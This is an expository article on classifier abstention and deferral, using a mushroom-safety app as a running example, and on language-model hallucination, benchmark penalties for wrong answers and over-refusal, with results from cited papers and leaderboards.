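A fixed price for abstaining ignores the fact that an expert may be better at some inputs than others. In learning to defer, a program also learns from the expert's past answers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all errors cost 1 and the expert's time is free, the program should defer when

max_y p(y|x) ≤ P(expert is right | x)

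If the expert is wrong equally often on every input, this reduces to Chow's rule, with the expert's error rate as the price.

To train such a program, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of classes. The loss for each example is the negative logarithm of the output for the true class. If the expert was right about that example, the loss also includes the negative logarithm of the output for "defer". Suppose the most probable class has a probability of 0.6 and the expert is right 90% of the time on similar inputs. With perfect training, the outputs are 0.6/1.9 = 0.32 for that class and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for "defer", so the program defers.

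An engineer could also train the classifier alone and then compare its confidence with the expert's accuracy, but this can fail. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the inputs form two groups, the classifier is too simple to handle both, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each, while one trained with the expert can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

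The full cost of deferring is the expected cost of the expert's own errors plus a fee, as in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026). When error costs are very unequal, even rare expert errors matter. Suppose a mushroom expert charges 0.4 and mistakes 1 in 100 poisonous mushrooms for edible ones, but never the reverse. Deferring then costs 0.4 + 0.01 × 1,000q, or 0.4 + 10q. A perfect expert at the same fee would be worth consulting up to a 60% chance of poison. This expert is worth consulting only up to about 5.5%, because above that the app does better by answering "poisonous" itself.

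The expert may also be another model (*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, 2025). *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends the method to several experts by adding a class for each.

### A bound on the error rate

A threshold may look good on a small test set by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) propose a method that accounts for this. The engineer supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate, a small probability of failure δ, and m labelled examples that the classifier hasn't seen.

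The program sorts the examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the n examples that the classifier would answer and the e errors among them. Then it finds the error rate b that solves

Σ_{j=0}^{e} (n choose j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ/k

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing e or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. If b is below the target, the program lowers the threshold so that the classifier answers more inputs. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. It repeats this k times, where k is log₂ m rounded up, and divides δ by k to account for trying k thresholds.

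The true error rate on answered inputs is at most the final b, with probability at least 1 − δ. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) makes explicit that this probability is over the random choice of labelled examples. The bound holds even if the confidence score is poor, but b may then be far from the target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001. With a target error rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, their classifier answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 2% on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 network answered 26% of the images when only its first guess counted and 59% when any of its top five guesses counted.

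The bound weights all errors equally, and Geifman and El-Yaniv leave separate limits for the two kinds of error to later work. The mushroom app's makers could apply the method only to "edible" answers, where every error is dangerous. But to show that fewer than 1 in 2,000 of those mushrooms are poisonous, with δ at 0.001, they would need about 19,000 test mushrooms that the app calls edible, none of them poisonous.

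### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The program scores each of n labelled calibration examples as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true class. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as a cutoff. With 99 examples, this is the 90th lowest score. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

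The method works because, if the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples carries no information. The guarantee holds even with a bad classifier, but the sets are larger. A program can turn the sets into decisions by answering when the set contains exactly one label and abstaining otherwise.

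The 90% is an average over all inputs, so it can hide a dangerous failure. If 5% of mushrooms are poisonous, the sets could omit the right label for every poisonous mushroom and still reach 90% by including it for 95% of the edible ones. Class-conditional conformal prediction fixes this by calculating a separate cutoff for each class. Even then, a 10% failure rate is much too high for the app. If it labeled a tenth of the poisonous mushrooms edible, those errors would cost an average of 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5 per mushroom checked.

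Reducing the failure rate for poisonous mushrooms to 0.1% requires at least 999 poisonous calibration examples. With fewer, the cutoff position is beyond the end of the list, and the program must include "poisonous" in every set. The guarantee limits the share of poisonous mushrooms that the app calls edible, but a forager wants to know what share of the "edible" answers are wrong, which also depends on how common poisonous mushrooms are.

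Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed, can take costs into account directly. It limits the average of any loss that has a known maximum B and never rises as the program becomes more cautious. The program chooses the lowest level of caution at which

(total loss on the n calibration examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable average loss. The extra B allows for the worst that could happen on the next input. Suppose the loss is 1,000 when the app calls a poisonous mushroom edible and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5. With 9,999 calibration mushrooms, the app may make at most four such errors on them. With fewer than 1,999, it can't meet the condition even if it makes none.

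An app that always abstains would satisfy this limit, so its makers have to check separately that it gives an answer for enough mushrooms. The method also needs a maximum loss, so it is unsuitable when rare losses could be so large that nobody can bound them.

Conformal guarantees are averages over possible calibration sets as well as over inputs, so an unlucky set can lead to a higher loss. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound is stronger in this respect, because it holds for all but a small share of calibration sets. But none of these methods guarantees anything about an individual mushroom, or about mushrooms from a region that the calibration data didn't cover. An average can also hide differences between groups of inputs, and *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that abstaining can make them larger.

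### A test with unequal costs

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested conformal abstention on 15 public datasets, including credit defaults, card fraud and truck failures. Each dataset had two classes, and the rarer one made up 0.17% to 30% of cases. The experiments used seven types of model, three calibration settings and ten random seeds, for 3,150 runs. A missed case cost 10 and a false alarm cost 1. The target for the conformal methods was to include the right label 90% of the time.

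Ordinary conformal prediction included the right label for only 30.5% of the rare cases on average, while the class-conditional version included it for 92.2%. In the truck data, where 1.7% of the records were air-pressure system failures, the figures were 0.8% and 89.8% for one family of models. This is strong evidence that a guarantee for all cases overall doesn't ensure the same reliability for a rare class.

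The evidence on costs is weaker. With the cost of a human review set at 0.5, a class-conditional method adjusted for costs had an average cost of 0.313 per case, while a classifier that never abstains and uses the cost-based threshold of 1/11 averaged 0.510. But a table in the same paper puts that classifier's cost at 0.340, and the cost of review can't explain the difference because the classifier never sends cases to review. The adjusted method's saving is 39% if the 0.510 figure is right and only 8% if the 0.340 figure is. The same table gives the adjusted method a cost of 0.021 while it sends 72% of cases to reviewers, which is possible only if the cost of a review is close to zero.

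The test also left out the most obvious competitor, the general form of Chow's rule. With these costs and a review price of 0.5, that rule would abstain when the chance of the rare class is between 5% and 50%. Singh and colleagues included a program that abstains when its confidence is low, but it has the same fault as the 90% rule for mushrooms. The test therefore leaves unclear whether conformal abstention would beat the expected-cost rule when both use the same probabilities.

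Another result suggests that the program used for comparison was too easy to beat. Singh and colleagues report that as the cost of a missed case rises from 5 to 50, the highest cost at which human review is still worthwhile rises from 0.82 to 4.35. But a program could label every doubtful case positive at a cost of at most 1 per case, so a review costing 4.35 would not be worthwhile. The high figure probably reflects costly mistakes by the comparison program.

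The reviewers were simulated, and in the main results they were always right. The savings persisted as long as the reviewers' error rate stayed below 18%. Singh and colleagues warn that real reviewers get tired, so a system that abstains often could raise their error rate.

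## Whether confidence scores find the dangerous inputs

Abstention prevents harm only if the classifier abstains on the inputs it would otherwise get dangerously wrong. The classifier decides whether to abstain using a score, usually the highest class probability, which should meet three requirements. Wrong answers should get lower scores than right ones. If one error costs 1,000 times as much as another, the probability of the costly class has to be accurate even when it is tiny. The score should also fall when an input is unlike anything in the training data. A score can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

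### Ranking errors below correct answers

Suppose the mushroom app names the right species for 90% of mushrooms. If every correct answer had a higher score than every wrong one, the app could answer up to 90% of inputs without error. If it answered 95%, its accuracy would be 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real classifiers fall short of this ideal. They trace the gap to five causes: ambiguous inputs, a model too simple for the task, scores in the wrong order, too little test data, and a mixture of imperfect training and changes in the inputs. Even perfect probabilities would leave a gap if two species look the same in photographs.

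Better calibration does little to improve the order of the confidence scores. Many calibration methods adjust the scores without reordering them, so at any given coverage the program answers the same inputs and makes the same errors. Temperature scaling, the most common method, can change the order, because it divides the network's raw class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the app gives one mushroom a 55% chance of being one species and a 45% chance of being another. It gives a second mushroom a 60% chance of being one species and a 5% chance of being each of eight others. With a constant of 2, the top probabilities become 53% and 30%, so the first mushroom now has the higher score.

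Such swaps seem to matter little in practice. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks reduced it the most. Calibration still matters when costs fix a program's threshold, for example at 1/1,001, because correcting the probabilities then changes which inputs the program answers.

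*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser's doctoral thesis, gives a small example of a ranking failure on a rare case. The training data had 1,000 points of one class clustered together and a single point of another class far away. Rabanser trained simple classifiers with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence. All the private classifiers got the rare point wrong, and the stricter the privacy setting, the more confident they were in the wrong answer. Raising the confidence threshold would therefore be a poor way to catch the error. A mushroom app trained with strict privacy on a collection with only one death cap could fail in the same way.

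To check whether a score's ranking of inputs could be improved, engineers can train a second, small network to predict the classifier's errors from the classifier's internal features. When Rabanser and Papernot did this on CIFAR-10, the second network added almost nothing to the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100 and a collection of car photographs, it predicted errors better than an ordinary network's confidence did, so the features contained information that was missing from the confidence score.

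### Accuracy at very small probabilities

The usual measure of calibration is too coarse for the mushroom app. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width, and computes

Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. The top bin runs from 93.3% to 100%. For an app that separates edible from poisonous mushrooms, this one bin holds every "edible" answer with a chance of poison between 0 and 6.7%, although the app's threshold is about 0.1%.

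Suppose the app gives 10,000 mushrooms a 0.01% chance of being poisonous, when 0.5% of them are. The calibration error is only 0.49 percentage points, but the app calls all of them edible, including the 50 poisonous ones. Errors within a bin can also cancel out. If the app gives half the mushrooms in a bin a 0.01% chance when 0.5% of them are poisonous, and the other half a 1% chance when 0.51% are, the measured calibration error is zero.

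Histogram binning, one method of recalibration, can make matters worse because it replaces all the scores in a bin with a single value. If 0.5% of the mushrooms in the lowest-risk bin are poisonous, the app will never give a mushroom a risk below 0.5%, so it will never answer "edible". Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for abstention because it erases the order within each bin.

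A tester could use narrower bins near zero, but NIST's rule of thumb requires 30 observed errors, so a bin with a true risk of 0.1% would need about 30,000 mushrooms.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If someone photographs a species that wasn't in the training data, the app still divides 100% of the probability among the species that were, and it may give one of them a large share.

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, tested this on ImageNet. They arranged the 1,000 classes in a tree by visual similarity, as measured by a network. They trained classifiers on 266 classes from one side of the tree, then mixed in test images from 266 classes on the other side. They compared eight training methods and six measures of uncertainty. Averaging the predictions of several ordinary networks and using MIMO were the best ways to separate known from unknown classes.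 MIMO is a single network that learns to classify several images at once, so it can give several predictions for one image. Temperature scaling had only a mild effect.

The unknown classes in this test came from the opposite side of the tree, so they looked quite different from the known ones. The mushroom app's task is harder in this respect, because an unknown species of Amanita may look very much like a known one.

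### Comparisons of confidence scores

Unfamiliar inputs and errors overlap only partly. The app may correctly identify a field mushroom photographed from a strange angle, and it may misidentify a death cap in an ordinary picture. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) complained in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that four research fields were studying classifier failures, each with its own measures and rival methods, and that these fields ignored most of the reasons classifiers fail. Rabanser and Papernot report that the large comparison by Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues also found that the plain highest class probability was often hard to beat.

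Later work supports this. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 19 existing scores and one of their own on five ImageNet networks, using 77 sets of test images. In 75 of the sets, ordinary photographs were altered with one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur, at one of five strengths. Another set contained natural photographs that fool classifiers, and the last contained drawings and other artistic versions of the classes. The table gives averages over the 77 sets for three of the networks. Each figure is an AUC, here the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

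| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy (from the raw class scores) | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Distance to class averages (Mahalanobis) | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Distance to nearby training images | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| CANARY (Shin and Kim) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

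Energy and the two distance scores come from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, and all of them did worse than the highest class probability at finding errors. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis score ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. CANARY combines the highest class probability with a measure of how typical the image is of the class the network chose. It matched or beat the plain probability in 382 of 385 comparisons on the main measure, but its average gains in the table are below 0.01. Shin and Kim acknowledge that it can't detect an input that looks typical of the wrong class, so it can't detect a death cap that looks just like an edible species.

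A smaller experiment with undistorted images had a similar result. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUC of 0.923 for the highest class probability and 0.822 for the distance to the average of the predicted class. Combining two confidence scores gave an AUC of 0.924, and adding this distance lowered it to 0.881.

The way researchers summarise a risk-coverage curve also affects such comparisons. The ordinary area under the curve gives the most weight to the most confident errors. If a classifier ranks 10,000 inputs from most to least confident, an error in first place adds about 14 times as much to the area as an error in 5,000th place. In 2024, Traub and colleagues proposed dividing the number of errors by the number of all inputs instead of only the answered ones, which reduces that ratio to about two. Shin and Kim used both measures, and CANARY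 came first or practically tied for first on both.

Both measures still assume uniform costs, as does Rabanser and Papernot's gap. These comparisons are good evidence about which scores find errors in general, but a score could do well in all of them and still miss most of the dangerous errors.

### Groups that benefit less from abstention

Abstention can raise a classifier's overall accuracy while lowering its accuracy on one group of inputs. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* tested this on five datasets in which a misleading feature usually goes with the right label. In one, the task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom may not have been diagnosed yet.

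Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell. On three other datasets, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others. On the fifth, a language task with pairs of sentences, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered half the inputs, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

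The paper explains these results with margins. It measures confidence on a scale where a 50% probability counts as zero. An answer's margin is its confidence if the answer is right, and the negative of its confidence if the answer is wrong. With a threshold of t, the classifier is right when the margin is t or higher, wrong when it is −t or lower, and abstains in between.

Suppose the margins in a large group follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The margins in a small group, which makes up 5% of all inputs, follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.5 and the same standard deviation. The table shows the accuracy of the answers.

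| Group | No abstention | Threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | 84% | 96% |
| Small group | 31% | 18% |
| All inputs | 81% | 93% |

Most of the confident answers in the small group are wrong. Abstaining on the doubtful inputs removes 78% of the group's right answers but only 55% of its wrong ones. The paper proves that for a wide range of symmetric curves, including this one, a group's accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below 50%.

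Abstention still reduces the number of wrong answers in the small group, from 69 to 31 per 100 inputs. If the fallback is a reliable expert, this makes the group safer, but it benefits much less than the large group, where errors fall by 86%. Poisonous mushrooms that look like edible ones could easily be such a group, and nobody could tell from the app's overall accuracy.

Training can help if the data include group labels. The researchers trained models to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, which made the groups' margins much more alike. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst groups too, although small gaps remained on two datasets.

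### What a clean test can prove

If an app fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent test cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the tester needs about 47,000 cases.

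*CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that decides from video whether two cell-sized membrane bubbles are still connected. In a pilot with 11 real cases, it answered eight correctly and abstained on the only pair that had separated, which it would otherwise have got wrong. This is encouraging, but eight correct answers are too few to show that errors are rare, since they are compatible with an error rate of up to 31%.

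To be likely to pass a large test, a system must also be much safer than the limit. An app with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the limit, has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000.

To show that the app calls fewer than 1 in 10,000 poisonous mushrooms edible, the tester needs all 30,000 test cases to be poisonous. If one mushroom in twenty is poisonous, collecting that many at random means checking about 600,000 mushrooms. Thirty photographs of the same mushroom don't count as thirty independent cases.

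Testing many thresholds on the same data further increases the number of cases needed. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and divided the 5% chance of error among them. The upper bound on the error rate of a rule with no observed errors is then about 8.7/n instead of 3/n, so establishing a bound of 1 in 10,000 would take about 87,000 cases without an error. With only 250 labelled images and a target error rate of 5%, no threshold on the distance score passed.

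### When the inputs change

The 3/n bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the test cases, and Gogulapati states that such guarantees don't cover arbitrary changes. A weaker bound holds if the change is limited. If the app fails as often on each kind of mushroom as before, and no kind is more than w times as common in the new woods as in the test, the overall failure rate can grow by a factor of at most w, and the bound becomes 3w/n.

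For example, suppose young mushrooms make up 1% of a clean test of 30,000 but 20% of the photographs that users take in early autumn. With w = 20, the bound rises from 0.01% to 0.2%. If users photograph a species that never appeared in the test, no finite w is large enough, and the test gives no bound.

Confidence scores often get worse at the same time, so abstention can't reliably compensate. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap from a perfect ranking widened as they corrupted images more strongly, and also when a cancer detector received images from a different hospital.

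*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) distinguishes a lack of data from a change in the world. One experiment used 100,000 film ratings to test a program that predicted how users would rate films. The program's confidence depended on the number of earlier ratings for the user or the film. The table shows the typical error, in rating points, on the predictions that remained after the program abstained on the least confident ones.

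| Share abstained | New users | Later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 |

Abstention helped steadily for new users. But when Doku trained the program on early ratings and tested it on later ones, abstaining on more than 10% of the predictions made the rest less accurate. A large number of old ratings is a poor sign of reliability if people's tastes have changed. The mushroom app would have the same problem if its confidence depended on how many training photographs it had of a species, and users began photographing that species in a different season.

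### Which remedies work

Ensembles have the broadest support. Averaging several networks helped with ranking in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments and with unknown classes in Belghazi and Lopez-Paz's. On Doku's later ratings, abstaining on the predictions with the most disagreement among five models lowered the error from 1.024 to 1.001, though it rose slightly at one point as abstention increased. Ensembles work because separately trained networks tend to agree on clear inputs and disagree on doubtful ones. But if the networks share a training set in which nearly all mushrooms with a certain look are edible, they may all confidently classify a death cap with that look as edible.

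Strict privacy requirements can cancel the advantage of ensembles. Rabanser's thesis reports the area between each method's accuracy curve and that of a perfect ranking, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10 without privacy, the area was 0.007 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.019 for the highest class probability. At the strictest privacy setting, the ensemble did worse, at 0.222 compared with 0.205, because its five networks had to share one privacy allowance. Rabanser instead saves copies of a single network during training and abstains when the earlier copies disagree with the final answer. This method scored 0.009 without privacy and 0.152 at the strictest setting.

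Detectors of unfamiliar inputs help with species missing from the training data, but Shin and Kim's results suggest that they shouldn't replace the highest class probability as a way to find errors. Combining the two is safer, but the gains are small, and a poor combination can do harm, as the CIFAR-10 experiment showed.

The evidence is thinnest for separate detectors of named high-cost classes, such as a program that looks only for death caps. The closest test is another of Doku's experiments, in which a classifier learned to flag the 5% of film ratings with the largest prediction errors. Its AUC fell from about 0.71 on the training data to between 0.61 and 0.62 on new users, new films or later ratings. The drop might be smaller for a detector of a fixed class such as death caps, because the kinds of ratings that are badly predicted change with the prediction program and its users.

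Such a detector would be worthwhile only if it raised few false alarms. Suppose one mushroom in 1,000 is a death cap and the app calls 1% of death caps edible. If each of those errors counts as 1,000 lost meals, together they amount to 0.001 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.01 lost meals per mushroom checked. If sending a mushroom to an expert counts as 0.5 lost meals, even a detector that catches every death cap loses more meals than it saves once it flags over about 2% of the mushrooms the app would have correctly called edible.

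The benefit also depends on whether the two programs fail on the same photographs. If the app and the detector each miss 1% of death caps, together they miss 1 in 10,000 when their misses are independent, but 1 in 100 when they miss the same ones. To show that the pair misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, the makers would need about 30,000 photographs of different death caps, with at least one program catching each.

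## Language models and the price of a wrong answer

A language model writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to how likely it is to come next. It can abstain without any added mechanism by writing "I don't know", but it often writes something plausible and false instead, which researchers call a hallucination. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom have worked at OpenAI, attribute much of the problem to how developers grade their models.

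### Grading that rewards guesses

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. A model that knows none of 1,000 people's birthdays can name random dates, get about three right and 997 wrong, and outscore a model that declines all 1,000 questions. This scoring penalizes abstaining as much as an error, so under Chow's rule a model should never abstain, however doubtful its answer.

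Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column below gives the score per 100 questions when each wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is better than GPT-5-mini, but it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead had come from guessing more often.

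Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks from four leaderboards, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a hallucination can still score higher than an abstention. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but developers report results on many of them when they release a model.

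One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also measures calibration. This doesn't solve the problem, because a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated.

### How hallucinations begin

Grading may explain why hallucinations persist, but they begin earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove this by turning writing into a classification problem. Take an equal mixture of valid statements and random false ones, and call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Then

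share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The term δ compares how much of the model's own text and how much of the training text lies above the 1/E cutoff. Ordinary pretraining keeps the difference small. For a birthday, V/E is also small, since 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones must therefore write false ones, even if its training text contains no errors.

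Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

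Later training can still remove these errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, points out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else.

### Stating a confidence target

The 2025 version proposes that each test question should state a confidence target, t, and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. With a chance p of being right, answering has an expected score of

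p − (1 − p)L

which is above 0 when p > L/(1 + L). To make this threshold equal to t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 at a target of 0.5, 3 at 0.75, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. The 2025 version mistakenly gives 2 for a target of 0.75, which is the penalty for a target of two-thirds. The 2026 version gives 3. For a target t, a test can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining and none for an error. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t.

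Some school exams have long taken points off for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also used penalties to score language models, but usually without stating the penalty in the question. A model that answers often then scores best when the penalty is low, and one that often abstains scores best when it is high. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best at every level by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues want to add stated penalties to the benchmarks that developers already care about, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

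The proposal's main weakness is that people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a chatbot a question. A model could learn to follow a stated target in tests but keep guessing in ordinary conversations.

### AA-Omniscience

Some newer benchmarks do take points off for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The main score runs from −100 to 100:

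100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / (all questions)

Partly right answers and abstentions add nothing. The penalty is therefore 1, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5.

When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. The best models have improved greatly since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The test is also harder than it was, because the October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy.

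The two figures imply that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which it defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

For Fable 5.2, the leading model, this is 12/21, so it still gives a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it can't answer correctly.

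Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A low rate means little by itself, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Neither Gemini model is among the top three on the main score, so each answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

The choice of penalty can decide which kind of model scores higher. Suppose a rival model gets 65% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it answers 1.4% of all questions wrongly. The table shows both models' scores per 100 questions if neither changes its answers.

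| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 65 |
| 1 | 67 | 63.6 |
| 3 | 43 | 60.8 |
| 9 | −29 | 52.4 |

Fable 5.2 and its rival tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 1.3, which corresponds to a confidence target of 57%. Fable 5.2 would be the better choice when wrong answers carry no penalty, and its rival would be better for anyone who needs to be 75% sure.

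Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its overall index for ranking models. According to the AI writer Sebastian Raschka, accuracy counts for 10% of that index and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) for 5%. If both enter the index directly, another right answer can lower a model's score. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered one of the nine questions in every 100 that it now leaves unanswered or partly answered. Its accuracy would rise by one point, which would add 0.10 to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, which would subtract 0.14. The main AA-Omniscience score doesn't have this problem, because it divides by all the questions.

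### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on SimpleQA, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The prompts described the penalties as partial credit for abstaining. The table shows the average score per question when a wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | Penalty not mentioned | Penalty stated | Stated, plus consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
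| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models did better when the prompt stated the penalty. They also abstained more as the penalty rose, in all cases but one, as Kalai and colleagues note. But the models didn't abstain nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the consistency check and would have done better by declining every question. Newer models may follow such instructions more closely.

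In the consistency check, the model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. When the prompt didn't mention a penalty, the check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of the questions and its right answers from 49% to 42%. The check is therefore an improvement for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. A developer who looks only at accuracy would leave the check out because it lowers accuracy by seven points.

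### Right answers lost to caution

The seven points are an example of over-refusal, declining questions the model would have answered correctly. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured over-refusal by making models give a best guess after every abstention. Their prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering is worthwhile above 70% confidence. It also asks the model how confident it is and lists principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

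The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. The last column is the share of the model's right answers that it withheld.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, among answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 97% | 53.3% | 0.6% |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 29% | 22.0% | 53.2% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 35.5% | 19.2% |
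| Threshold on the model's stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 17.8% |

Simply inviting the model to admit uncertainty eliminated more than half of its right answers. The same invitation made a small Llama model decline 99.8% of the questions. The I-CALM prompt eliminated fewer right answers, and Zong and colleagues found that, of its three parts, the announced payoff for abstaining had the largest effect. But GPT-5 mini followed the payoffs only loosely. If it had known its chance of being right on each question and answered only when that chance was above 70%, at most 30% of its answers would have been wrong.

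For this model, a threshold on stated confidence did slightly better than the elaborate prompt at the same coverage, but the prompt did better on the other two models.

### Why models answer anyway

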